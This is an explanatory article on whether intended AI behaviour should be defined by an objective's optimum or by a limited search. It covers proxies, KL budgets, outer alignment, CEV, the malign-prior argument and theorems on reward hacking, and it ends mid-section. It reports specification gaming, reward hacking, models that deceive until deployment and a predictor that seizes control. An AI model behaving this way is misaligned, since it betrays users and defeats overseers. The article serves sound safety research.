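# Defining intended AI behaviour by an ideal optimum or by a bounded search

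## What does it mean to define behaviour by an optimum or by a search?

Designers of an artificial intelligence (AI) system must first convey what they want from it, a task that *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) calls specification. A few jobs can be described quite precisely in a few words, such as identifying photographs of traffic lights. For most jobs, designers instead write down a score that roughly tracks what they want and have a computer search for behaviour that scores well. They must also decide, explicitly or by default, how much searching their definition of good behaviour assumes. They can define the intended behaviour as whatever would score highest in an unlimited search, or as what a limited search would find, such as the best of ten attempts or the first attempt to clear a set bar. The two definitions differ mostly in how much searching they require when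 the score is flawless, but they can pick out opposite behaviour when it is flawed, because a harder search finds more of the flaws.

### Terms

An *objective* is a function that assigns a number to each thing an AI system might do, with higher numbers for better things. For an assistant that drafts replies to customers' emails, a crude objective would be the share of customers who write back to say thank you. Many engineers minimize an error instead of maximizing a score, which changes only the sign. A *policy* is the rule that turns a situation into an action. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) defines a language model's policy as a probability distribution over possible completions of a prompt, so the assistant might answer the same email with an apology 70% of the time and a refund offer 30% of the time.

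*True value* is how good an outcome is by the standard people care about, which here is whether the customer ends up better off. Nobody can measure it in full. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, calls the true reward an idealization, which experimenters approximate with independently written tests or expert review. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) instead used the score of a separate "gold" model in place of true value and tracked it as optimization went on.

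A *proxy* is the measurable score that a search optimizes in place of true value. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm whose designers wanted it to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. They rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, and it learned to flip the red block upside down. That flip is an *exploit*, an option that the proxy scores highly although its true value is low. A *reward model* is a proxy that engineers train instead of writing by hand. It learns from people's comparisons of pairs of outputs to predict which output they would prefer, and it gives each new draft a score, such as 0.8. Lambert says that even a nearly perfect reward model at best correlates with how well the finished chatbot performs.

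The *argmax* of a function is the option with the highest value under that function. If three drafts score 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4, the argmax is the draft that scored 0.9. A *base distribution* is the trusted source of options, such as the replies experienced staff would write or a language model's drafts before any optimization against the proxy. A *search budget* is the stated limit on a search, such as "read ten drafts and stop". It can also cap computing time or the distance a policy may move from the base distribution. These caps control different things. Wahi notes that limiting the length of a system's written instructions restricts the text but not the behaviour, because one added line can change behaviour a great deal.

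For distance the usual measure is *KL divergence*, after the statisticians Kullback and Leibler. For a policy P and a base distribution Q,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log( P(x) / Q(x) ),

where the sum runs over all options x, and the natural logarithm gives a result in units called nats. A policy identical to the base has a divergence of 0. One that returns only the higher-scoring half of the base's drafts, in their old proportions, has a divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats. One that always returns a type of draft which the base produces once in a thousand times has log 1,000, about 6.9 nats. Engineers who train chatbots follow this figure closely, and Lambert writes of their spending a "KL budget".

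KL divergence measures how far a policy has moved from the base, not how much harm the move does. In Wahi's example, three outputs are equally likely and all worthless, but the proxy wrongly scores one of them at 1. One policy is 0.28 nats from the base and has shifted away from the misscored output, and the proxy overrates it by 0.15. Another is only 0.013 nats from the base but has shifted towards that output, and the proxy overrates it by 0.4.

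### The two definitions side by side

An *ideal target* defines intended behaviour as whatever maximizes an objective, no matter how much search it would take to find. An *achievable target* defines it as the result of a limited search.

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, wrote down a pair of definitions that shows the contrast in a bare form. Let V(f) be the expected value that an agent earns in its environment when it follows f, a complete table of what to do after every possible history of observations. The perfectly rational agent follows

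f\* = argmax V(f), over all conceivable f.

For an agent that has to run on a particular machine M, they put instead

l\* = argmax V(l, M), over all programs l that M can run.

Their example is tournament chess on a personal computer. The perfectly rational player makes whatever moves win the most points against its opponents. No program on that computer can play this way, because searching every line of play to the end would take far longer than the game clock allows. But at least one of the programs that fit in the computer's memory must do best, so the second definition always describes something that could exist.

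It still contains an argmax, because it limits the machine but not the designer's search for the best program. Other achievable targets limit the maximizing itself, in three ways. A *threshold* accepts any option that reaches a set level, such as any draft that scores 0.8 or more. This is *satisficing*, a term from the economist Herbert Simon. *Capped selection*, as in a *quantilizer*, draws at random from the top share of a base distribution, without further favouring the higher-ranked options. In *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the base distribution might weight each action by how likely a human is to take it. A *budgeted procedure* fixes the steps and accepts the result, such as drawing ten drafts, scoring them and sending the highest-scoring one. Researchers call this example *best-of-n*, here with n equal to 10.

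An ideal target defines intended behaviour as a single option, or several that tie for first place. A threshold defines it as a set of options, all equally intended. Capped selection and best-of-n define it as a probability distribution, so a single reply will rarely show that the assistant has departed from its target. Someone has to look at many replies, or at the procedure itself, to find that out.

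Simon, in *From substantive to procedural rationality*, made much the same distinction for economics. He calls behaviour substantively rational when it suits the given goals and conditions, whatever produced it, and procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation. Finding the cheapest diet that meets a list of nutritional limits is a problem with one right answer, which standard methods can find. Finding the shortest tour through many towns also has a right answer, but the number of possible tours grows so quickly with the number of towns that Simon saw no point in prescribing the best one, and instead wanted a theory of efficient ways to find good ones.

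Definitions at the optimum are common in writing on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, a post on the Alignment Forum, counts an objective as "outer aligned" only if the models that would perform optimally on it, with perfect training and unlimited data, have aims that would be safe to carry out fully. One reader asked how much power this definition assumes. A weak robot with the goal of beating its owner at chess looks harmless because it can only find good moves, but a far stronger robot with the same goal might drug the owner's tea. The goal was therefore always bad as an ideal target, though it may be acceptable when combined with a small enough search budget.

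### Target, training and decision

Both definitions specify a target, meaning what the system should do. The target is separate from the training that shapes the system and from the decision procedure the system runs when an email arrives. Any one of the three can involve maximizing without the others doing so. A company might define the right reply as the best possible one, train its assistant through many small adjustments, and then have it write and send a single draft without searching through alternatives. Another company might define its target as a random draw from the best tenth of its staff's replies, and use a lot of computation to work out where that tenth begins.

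Rudner and Toner distinguish between what designers want (the ideal specification), the proxy they build in (the design specification) and what the system actually does (the revealed specification). In their example, a robot should move a mug in reasonable time without breaking anything. The designers might write a formula that rewards distance from other objects and penalizes slowness, but the robot's behaviour after deployment may show that the formula left something out.

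Training, for its part, need not reach the top of its own objective. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method for chatbots, engineers look for the policy with the highest value of

expected reward − β × KL divergence from the starting model,

where a larger β holds the policy closer to its start. On paper this is an argmax. In practice the engineers stop somewhere on the way up, and the model they get depends on where they stopped as well as on the formula.

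How the trained system makes decisions is a separate question. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) considers trained models that run their own search, for an objective that may differ from the one used in training. The paper calls the match between the programmers' intention and the training objective *outer alignment*, and the match between the training objective and the model's own objective *inner alignment*. Choosing between an ideal and an achievable target is part of outer alignment, because it concerns which objective to state and how much search to include in its definition, though a model can still fail to learn a well-chosen target.

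### A worked example

Suppose that the email assistant's base distribution contains two kinds of draft. The numbers are fictitious and deliberately simple.

| Kind of draft | Share of drafts | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 999 in 1,000 | uniform between 0 and 1 | equal to the score |
| Exploit | 1 in 1,000 | 2 | −10 |

An exploit might be a confident, polished message assuring a customer that a dangerous appliance is safe to use. The reward model gives the message a high score for its tone and has no information about the appliance.

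An ordinary draft is worth 0.5 on average, so a random draft from the base distribution has an expected true value of

0.999 × 0.5 + 0.001 × (−10) = 0.4895,

or about 0.49. The argmax of the proxy is an exploit, because 2 exceeds every ordinary score, and an exploit is worth −10. With this proxy, an assistant that does no selecting at all serves customers far better than one that hits the ideal target exactly.

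If the proxy is repaired so that an exploit scores −10, its true value, the exploit drops to the bottom of the ranking and the argmax becomes an ordinary draft worth 1, or as near to 1 as any draft comes. No limited search can beat that. With a perfect proxy, the argmax is the right answer, and a limited search's only advantage is that it needs less computation, which can be reason enough to use one. *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (Simon, 1978) describes two ways of coping with a problem too big to solve: simplifying it until the optimum of the simplified problem can be computed, or keeping more of the real problem and accepting a decision that is good enough. A proxy is a simplification of this kind, and its argmax is the best option only for the simplified problem.

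Some kinds of error don't affect the ideal target. Wahi points out that adding a constant to every score doesn't change the ranking or the selected output; an argmax needs only a proxy that ranks the truly best option first. But a proxy can be accurate for almost every option and still rank the wrong one first. The original proxy scores 99.9% of drafts exactly right and overrates drafts by an average of 0.012 points, but its one error puts the exploit at the top of the ranking. If the proxy had given the exploit 0.5 instead of 2, it would have overrated it by 10.5 points instead of 12, and the argmax would have been a good ordinary draft.

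How much an error matters also depends on the search. An assistant that sends its first draft is worth 0.49 with either the flawed or the repaired proxy, because the score doesn't affect which draft it sends. Krakovna and colleagues similarly argue that when a task description used in training is slightly wrong, a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate solution far from the intended one, while a poorer algorithm would miss that solution and end up closer to what the designers meant. The safety case for an achievable target therefore depends on a search that is strong enough to improve on a random draft but too weak to settle on the exploit.

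## Why define the target at the optimum?

An assistant that behaves well only because its search is too weak to find an exploit in its objective will stop behaving well once its search is strong enough. Computers get faster and search methods improve, so an engineer who relies on this weakness has to keep checking that the system is still too weak to find the exploit. Supporters of the ideal target want an objective that stays safe however well a system pursues it, so they judge an objective by what happens at its optimum.

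### A wrong objective or a failure to learn it

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, built this idea into his 2020 definition of outer alignment, which requires every model that performs optimally on an objective to be *intent aligned*. A model is intent aligned if perfectly pursuing its apparent goal would not lead it to do anything people would judge bad or dangerous. The definition therefore uses the optimum twice, for the model's performance on the training objective and for its pursuit of whatever goal it has learned.

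The definition helps engineers find out what went wrong. Suppose the email assistant assures a customer that a dangerous appliance is safe. If the reward model ranks such messages highest, flawless training would produce more of them, and the engineers need a different objective. If it ranks them lowest, the objective is fine and the fault lies in what the assistant learned. Hubinger also allows for an assistant that has the right goal but is bad at achieving it in unfamiliar conditions. An example is an assistant that tries to warn the customer but misreads the appliance's serial number.

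Engineers can ask whether an objective is safe at the optimum before they choose a training method, and Hubinger thinks the answer will still hold when training methods change. For example, people still train image classifiers to predict the correct label, but they long ago replaced the plain neural networks that first did it well. After such a change, they may need to redo a safety argument about the network, but not one about the objective. Hubinger also considered requiring the objective to match people's values everywhere, up to a change of scale, but judged that nearly impossible. The test at the optimum is less strict because it concerns only what the objective ranks highest.

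### What happens as search improves

Hubinger cares about an optimum that no system will reach mainly because of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stands for once people optimize hard for it. An objective that works for today's systems may fail when their successors optimize harder for it. If the objective's optimum is safe, the stronger optimization at least leads toward a safe outcome.

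For example, the email assistant's repaired proxy scores an exploit at −10. With this proxy, the average true value of the reply rises from 0.49 when the assistant sends its first draft to 0.91 when it sends the best of ten drafts and 0.99 when it sends the best of a hundred, and nobody has to revise the target as the search grows.

A proxy that scores the exploit at 0.5 also passes. An assistant that sends its first draft sends an exploit once in a thousand emails. One that sends the highest-scoring of ten drafts sends an exploit only when the ten include one and all the ordinary drafts score below 0.5, which happens about twice in 100,000 emails. Limiting this assistant's search would therefore make it less safe.

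As the same example shows, and as Hubinger accepts, safety at the optimum doesn't guarantee safety on the way there. A model with some other aim might also behave well in training only to get deployed. The top of the ranking also has to be right, and theorems on imperfect objectives show that this is a demanding requirement.

Defining the target at the optimum also requires knowing what the optimum is. Hubinger compares several ways of training a model with human help, and he prefers imitation because he can describe its optimum. In this method, the model learns to imitate a person who can consult the model itself. At the optimum, this amounts to a person who consults perfect imitations of people, who consult further imitations, and so on. That is a strange organization, but its members act like people, so one can reason about what they would do. If the model instead learns to maximize the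 person's approval, every level of the organization contains a system looking for whatever answer wins approval, and people are easy to flatter and mislead. If two models learn to debate in front of a human judge, the optimum is superhuman play in a game that nobody has seen played well.

One commenter objected that the tree of people is trivially safe if their instructions allow them to answer only simple arithmetic questions, so calling the tree safe means little without saying how capable it is. Hubinger agreed and restated his view as a bet that real people with careful instructions would more likely be too weak than dangerous.

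### Solving the problem with unlimited computing power

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, starts at the optimum for a different reason. He argues that people who cannot describe a solution even for an impossibly large computer do not yet understand their problem. He calls the search for such descriptions *unbounded analysis*, and his main example is chess.

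Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, considered a machine that follows every legal line of play to the end and then works backwards, choosing the best move at each turn, assuming the opponent does the same. This search is finite, but no computer could complete it. The Spectator's *It's a knockout* explains how Shannon estimated the number of games. A typical position offers about 30 moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities, and forty moves by each side give 10¹²⁰. Shannon then considered programs that look a few moves ahead and count the pieces. After several more new ideas, the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

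In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton. He correctly inferred that it hid a human player, but he also argued that no machine could play chess, because each step in arithmetic follows from the one before, whereas the next position in chess depends on what the opponent decides. Yudkowsky credits Poe with noticing the hard part, the branching of possible moves. Poe lacked the idea of a search that covers all the branches, and better gears would not have supplied it. He also took the Turk's occasional defeats as evidence of a human inside, since he thought a true machine would always win and seems not to have imagined one that plays only fairly well.

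Yudkowsky thinks AI alignment is closer to Poe's position than to Shannon's. Nobody knows how to write a program that would be a benevolent AI even with unlimited computing power, so practical programs have nothing to approximate yet. He therefore considers AIXI a step forward. AIXI is Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an agent that maximizes a reward signal with unlimited computation. Because the description is complete, critics could for the first time identify exactly where such an agent's goals differ from ours.

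Yudkowsky also lists ways the method goes wrong. Nobody can run the programs, so some mistakes go unnoticed. A solution may also assume away the difficulty. For example, an agent with unlimited computing power that wants to build a successor could simulate it exactly to check whether it shares the agent's goals. But the agent would have to be larger than the successor to do so, and the question was how to trust a mind at least as capable as one's own. In other cases a researcher gives the difficulty a symbol without solving it, such as a term for "the effects of damage to the agent's own hardware" with no way to calculate it. Yudkowsky treats a paper that was very easy to write as a warning sign.

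An ideal is useful to a programmer only if it is what Yudkowsky calls *effective*, meaning that every step is spelled out. Shannon's ideal meets this standard, although it would take too long to run. Yudkowsky contrasts it with the advice of an imagined philosophy student, who tells a chess programmer to make "good moves", meaning wise and well-informed ones that nobody will later regret. The student describes what the programmer is looking for but doesn't explain how to find it.

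### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky also made the best-known attempt to define an ideal target for a very powerful AI. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, when the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A would grant his request without helping him. Yudkowsky uses *volition* to mean what Fred would choose if he knew where the diamond was. Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, applies this idea to all of humanity. The AI would do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be and had grown up further together, but only where those wishes agree.

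Yudkowsky would give an extrapolated wish less weight if it is hard to predict, contradicts itself or would baffle the person who supposedly holds it. He discounts instructions more heavily than warnings. For example, if our wiser selves would probably value cheesecake for reasons we can't follow, the AI shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop people from destroying existing cheesecake. Even this ideal includes a threshold for acting. If humanity's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should call a programmer or shut down instead of guessing.

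The argument for such an indirect target is that any list of goals written today would lock in today's mistakes. In *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account on Arbital, Yudkowsky asks what the ancient Greeks should have done if they had been building a superintelligence. If they had programmed in their own values, we might all be pursuing glorious deaths in battle. People may also find it easier to agree on an indirect target in advance, much as two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron can agree to let experiments settle it.

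Yet he doesn't recommend CEV for a first advanced AI. He calls it ideal for people who are extremely confident that they can align a system with a complicated target, and advises everyone else to start with an AI that performs a limited task. There are also risks in both checking the result and not checking it. If ancient Greek programmers had previewed the future chosen by their CEV, they might have been appalled by the lack of battles and overruled it, but they might have missed a fatal bug if they had refused to look.

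Philosophers had already criticised the underlying idea. A *full-information account* defines what is good for a person as what she would want for herself if she fully understood every life open to her. *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (Sobel, 1994) concludes that this approach is unworkable. It argues that some lives can only be judged by living them, and that living one can spoil a person's ability to experience another without bias. The ideal advisor might live them all in turn, with its memory wiped after each, and recover the memories at the end. But it would then remember hundreds of lives and have to judge what each was like for someone who remembered only one. It might also see an ordinary life as we would see our own after severe brain damage, and conclude that the person it advises would be better off dead.

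In his *Review of "Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good"*, Norlin (1995) describes two further problems that Connie Rosati raised. A person without empathy may have no reason to care what an empathetic version of herself would want for her. An advisor who could fully appreciate both a sympathetic life and an obtuse one might need to be so changeable that it had no character left on which to base a preference. Norlin thinks Rosati shows that such an advisor is hard to imagine, but not that it is impossible. He adds that her arguments don't apply to an account on which the advisor knows only what the person is capable of knowing. That account replaces an unlimited inquiry with a limited one, and he suspects that Rosati might accept it.

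In *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Luke Muehlhauser and a co-author defend CEV as a technique an AI could use to find out what is good for people. Such a technique can be useful without being right in every case, as a definition of a person's good would have to be. They suggest simulating many versions of a person, who have developed along different paths, and letting them vote and trade. No single advisor would then have to live every life, though the versions might still agree that the original person is better off dead. The pseudonymous writer gwern reaches a similar view in *Against utilitarianism*, tracing much of Sobel's argument to the premise that the judge must never err.

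This defence works only if there is an independent truth for the technique to get right. The philosopher David Enoch, whom gwern quotes, compares the ideal advisor to a watch. We have reason to keep the batteries charged because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a flat battery couldn't make the watch wrong. Similarly, improving people's knowledge and reasoning makes sense if it helps them discover what is already good for them, but it is harder to justify if their improved wishes are what make things good.

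CEV is also only partly effective in Yudkowsky's own sense, more so than what the philosophy student offered but much less so than what Shannon did. In the 2004 paper he calls the step from Fred's brain to Fred's volition "something complicated". Commenting on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, he argues that a computer could in principle model a person's decisions, correct the factual beliefs in the model and run it for longer. But he concedes that real decisions are messy and that getting coherent goals out of them is not trivial.

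### Is the optimum well defined?

Hubinger's definition depends on what counts as optimal performance. A model that has memorized its training examples scores perfectly on them but may do anything on other inputs. If such a model counts as optimal, no objective is outer aligned. Hubinger replied that by perfect training and unlimited data he means that the model gives the optimal answer to every input it ever receives, including after deployment. A model that behaves well until deployment and then acts against its users is therefore not optimal, so he classes deception as a failure of inner alignment. His reply resolves the objection, but it means testing can't confirm that a model is optimal, because a finite set of tests never covers every later input.

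Another commenter pointed out that a program might return the right answer while hacking the computer it runs on. Hubinger responded by counting all of a model's effects on the world as part of its output.

Other readers wanted the terms defined mathematically, including one researcher who found them confusing and asked for a precise version in at least a toy model. The definition relies on the goal that a perfect method would infer from a model's behaviour, and nobody has settled what makes such a method perfect. Hubinger said he mainly meant the intuitive idea of what an agent would do if it never made mistakes. He also revised one draft after a reader noticed that it defined outer alignment and intent alignment in terms of each other. He granted that a reward function may have no clear value over the whole world, and that the concept starts to break down in that case.

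In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem*, Alex Turner rejects the division between inner and outer alignment. He argues that human values are themselves failures of inner alignment, because the brain's reward circuitry shaped people who care about many things besides reward. Requiring a model to adopt its training objective exactly would, on his account, rule out the only process known to have produced humane values. He compares the training objective to a chisel, which needn't look like the statue it shapes. If he is right, we can infer little from an objective's optimum about the model that training will produce. Designers would still need some description of the model they want, so his argument counts against training on the ideal more than against having one.

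### Can perfect prediction be dangerous?

The optimum of prediction has caused one of the longer disputes in this field, even though prediction looks like a safe objective because the system only has to say what comes next. The standard ideal predictor uses the *Solomonoff prior*. It takes every computer program that could have produced the data so far and gives a program of length L bits a weight proportional to 2^−L, so a program ten bits shorter counts 1,024 times as much. It then combines the programs' predictions according to these weights. No computer can carry out this calculation exactly, however much time it has.

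Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that such a predictor could be *malign*. Mark Xu gives a detailed version of the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020). Very short programs can simulate whole universes, and some of those universes may contain beings with goals. If these beings realised that someone elsewhere was using the prior to make important decisions, they could make their universe output data that matched that person's observations until a crucial moment, then output whatever served their goals. Hubinger at first concluded that prediction fails his test, because he took perfect prediction to mean reasoning from this kind of prior.

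It is uncertain whether the beings could manage this. The blogger nostalgebraist objects in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* that nobody inside a program could compute the prior or simulate someone who was using it, so it's unclear how they would find their target. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), Cole Wyeth takes the argument more seriously than he used to, though with many reservations. He notes that the ideal predictor does not expect to be running on a computer inside the world it predicts, and an attacker might be able to exploit this mistake.

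In *Prediction can be outer aligned at optimum*, Lukas Finnveden accepts the danger but thinks Hubinger put it in the wrong category. Priors built on different programming languages make different predictions, so reasoning from one of them isn't the same as predicting perfectly. On Hubinger's own account, an optimal model gives the right answer on every input it receives. Simulated beings who want to influence our world have to make the model predict something false at some point, and a model that does so isn't optimal. The danger is that we can't tell such a model from an optimal one until it makes that false prediction, which makes this a problem of inner alignment.

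Finnveden does find a danger at the optimum when people act on the predictions. A system might achieve the lowest total error by making forecasts that lead us to make the world more predictable, for example by causing everyone's death. The danger depends largely on how one adds up the errors. Suppose that some string of text would drive researchers mad and make them hand control to a language model. A model that minimizes its total error over all time might output the string, take control and feed itself easy questions. A model that gives the best answer to each question separately would not, because the string is a wrong answer to the current question. Finnveden prefers the second definition, and he deliberately leaves out any influence the model might have other than through its answers.

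Even then, someone has to decide what the right answers are. A language model can receive prompts that nobody has written before, so no record shows how they should continue. One of Finnveden's suggestions is to ask how people would continue them if they became very good at predicting the training text. Another is to take all the futures that quantum chance could have produced from some past date, keep those in which researchers trained the same model on the same data, and average over the texts they held back for testing. Nobody could compute that average. Bounded optimality avoids uncomputable ideals by comparing only programs that a given machine can run, but it also needs a standard for scoring them. Shannon didn't have to choose a standard for chess, because the rules already define a win.

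## What does the optimum look like when the objective is slightly wrong?

Outside games like chess, designers have to estimate how good each option is, and some of their estimates will be wrong. A search for the highest estimate tends to pick an overrated option, even when the estimates are right on average.

### The optimizer's curse

Suppose three options are all worth exactly 0, and an analyst's estimate of each has a normally distributed random error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. No single estimate is biased, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so an analyst who picks it expects 0.85 on average and gets 0. With ten such options the average disappointment is 1.54, and with a thousand it is 3.24. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the *optimizer's curse* in 2006. In *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), they replaced some of their simulated figures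 but still found that the disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move apart.

They remedy this by combining each estimate with what the analyst expected beforehand. Suppose the analyst expects true values to vary around 0 with a variance of 1. Bayes' rule then divides an estimate by two if its error has a variance of 1, and by five if its error has a variance of 4. A reliable estimate of 3 becomes 1.5 and an unreliable estimate of 4 becomes 0.8, so the analyst should choose the option with the lower original estimate. If all the estimates are equally unreliable, however, they shrink by the same factor and keep their ranking, so the analyst avoids the disappointment but makes the same choice.

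The curse therefore does not always make the choice worse. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomized experiments, distinguishes overestimating the selected treatment from *regret*, the loss from failing to select the best one. The analyst with three worthless options has no regret, because nothing better was available. An optimum becomes dangerous when the options with the largest errors have a low true value, as with the email assistant's exploit.

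### A single wrong score

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) ask in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* how accurate a proxy must be to rule out the worst result. In their simplest model, the world is in one of a finite set X of states. People give each state a value f(x) between 0 and 1, and the trained agent gives it a score g(x) on the same scale. An *optimizer* of power k takes g and a starting distribution over the states and returns a new distribution. At k = 0 it changes nothing. As k grows, the expected score never falls, and in the limit all the probability moves to states that score at or near the maximum. The Boltzmann optimizer, for example, multiplies each state's starting probability by e^(k × g(x)) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

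A proxy g is *catastrophic* if, for every starting distribution and every optimizer, the expected true value approaches its lowest possible level as k grows without limit.

Training in this model guarantees only that the proxy g differs from people's values f on at most a share β of the states. Suppose that people value some states more than others but consider none perfect, so f(x) is always below 1. By Theorem 4.1, a catastrophic proxy can then meet this guarantee exactly when β is at least 1/|X|, where |X| is the number of states. Any smaller β would permit no errors, and a single error is enough to make the proxy catastrophic. If g gives the worst state a 1 and matches f everywhere else, the worst state becomes the only maximum of g.

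Perfect states offer some protection. If g leaves one of them at 1, that state ties for the maximum and some optimizers will choose it, so g isn't catastrophic. A catastrophic proxy must therefore lower the value of every perfect state and raise the value of a worst one. By Theorem 4.2, the limit is (m + 1)/|X| when m states are perfect and f takes at least three different values.

Cross and colleagues illustrate this with two trains approaching a junction, where an agent sets two switches. People give a value of 0.9 to letting both trains go straight. Making only the second train turn is worth 0.7, and making only the first turn is worth 0.4, because turns cause delays. If both trains turn, they crash, which is worth 0. The agent's scores are the same except that it gives the crash a 1, so it is wrong about one state in four. If all four settings start out equally likely, the Boltzmann optimizer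 produces these results:

| Power k | Chance of a crash | Expected true value | Expected true value with correct scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 31% | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 70% | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| 50 | 99% | 0.01 | 0.90 |

Larger junctions need stricter tests. A junction with twenty switches has more than a million possible settings, so a catastrophic agent could pass even a test that guarantees at most one wrong score per million.

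For worlds whose states vary continuously, such as the positions of atoms in a box, Cross and colleagues assume that f and g are continuous and that each reaches both 0 and 1. Their test now tolerates small errors everywhere. Testers sample states from some probability density, and the proxy passes if the chance that f and g differ by more than α is below β. By Theorem 5.1, a catastrophic proxy can pass however small α and β are. To build one, they trim f slightly so that it stays below 1, then add a spike that reaches 1 at a state where f is 0. The spike can be so thin that testers almost never sample it. Testers who knew the worst state could check it directly, but a spike right beside it would do nearly as much damage.

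A test could instead check that the agent's score depends on the right things. Suppose a restaurant's owners value both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, and training guarantees a score that rises with both. If the possible outcomes are bounded, the agent's optimum lies on the frontier, where neither quantity can rise unless the other falls, but it may be anywhere on that frontier. By Theorem 6.1, some permitted proxy leads to a true value of η or less exactly when the frontier contains a point with a true value that low. An agent might therefore serve as many meals as possible and give up satisfaction completely, even though its score rises with satisfaction.

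That is the worst scoring rule training would permit, and a modest error in the weights can do much less harm. Suppose that people value 2a + b, the agent maximizes a + 2b, and the possible outcomes are those with a² + b² ≤ 100. The best outcome is worth 22.4 to people, and the agent's choice is worth 17.9, or 20% less.

### Leaving something out

Many objectives fail because they omit something people care about, as the email assistant's reward model omits the safety of the appliance. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a robot whose proxy covers only some of the attributes that people value. More of any attribute is better, but resources are limited, and each attribute has a lowest possible level. The paper proves that if the robot settles at the proxy's optimum, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest level. If one were higher, the robot could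 still improve its proxy score by lowering that attribute and using the freed resources to increase one the proxy counts.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers value the sum of ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being, but the proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Because users' attention is limited, the squares of the four amounts can't add up to more than 100. Suppose that no amount can fall below 0, and that the system starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of diversity and well-being, a total of 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the total rises to 20, when all four amounts are 5, and then falls to 14.1 at the proxy's optimum, where diversity and well-being are both 0. In their simulation, people ended up worse off than at the start whichever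 two attributes the proxy included.

They also prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large if at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough and if moving the world far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Mathematicians call the second condition compactness.

In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth argues that the compactness of the set of possible states doesn't explain when proxies fail. Suppose that people value happiness x and beauty y equally, the proxy counts only happiness, and the possible states are those where 2^x + 2^y is at most 20 and neither amount is below 0. The best state has 3.32 of each, a total of 6.64. Maximizing the proxy gives 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. People who started with 3 of each, a total of 6, are worse off, but people who started with 2 of each, a total of 4, are slightly better off.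 The set of possible states is compact in both cases.

Compactness also fails whenever true value has a floor. But we can compress the scale of true value to give it a floor without changing how any two states rank. The robot then makes the same choice as before, and that choice is still worse than the best one.

Neth proposes a condition on the present state of the world instead. If some omitted attribute is above its minimum today, and every possible state that minimizes it is worse than today's, then optimizing the proxy will eventually leave people worse off than doing nothing. For example, a university department that maximizes its number of publications meets this condition if no number of papers could make up for their insignificance. The condition requires only a ranking of states, not a numerical scale. Like the theorem it is meant to improve on, it doesn't show how soon the harm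 begins.

### Which policies can the search reach?

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls two reward functions *hackable* if some change of policy raises the expected value of one and lowers that of the other. A pair is trivially unhackable if both functions rank all policies identically, or if one of them gives every policy the same value. The paper proves that, in any environment with finitely many states and actions, these are the only unhackable pairs when the search can reach every policy, including those that choose at random. Outside these trivial cases, a proxy that is simpler than the true objective can therefore mislead such a search.

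Their cleaning robot example helps show why random choice matters. The robot's owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 each, but the proxy counts only the attic and bedroom. If the robot must pick one of the eight possible sets of rooms, switching from one set to another never raises the proxy while lowering the true value. But suppose the robot can also clean the attic and bedroom 60% of the time and do nothing the rest of the time. This random policy scores 1.2 on both measures, while always cleaning the attic and kitchen scores 1 on the proxy and 2 in true value. Switching from the attic and kitchen to the random policy therefore raises the proxy but leaves the owner worse off.

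For a finite set of policies, non-trivial unhackable pairs always exist if at least two of the policies behave differently, but designers still have to find one. For instance, a proxy that counts only the attic ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen. Restricting the search to policies that score close to the proxy's maximum doesn't help, because that set still contains small random variations of every kind.

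Unhackability is a stricter requirement than safety at the optimum. The email proxy that scores an exploit at 0.5 is hackable because it ranks the exploit above an ordinary draft worth 0.4. Its highest-scoring output is still an excellent ordinary draft. Skalse and colleagues chose the stricter requirement because engineers can't predict which policies a search will pass through or where it will stop. They conclude that engineers should prevent hacking by restricting the available policies or limiting the optimization, or else avoid optimizing reward functions.

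### How much would designers have to specify?

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) measures the difficulty in bits of information. A *consequentialist* objective scores outcomes, regardless of the actions that led to them. In the paper's model, designers fix an objective of this kind in advance as a proxy, and an agent that knows how its environment works then maximizes it exactly.

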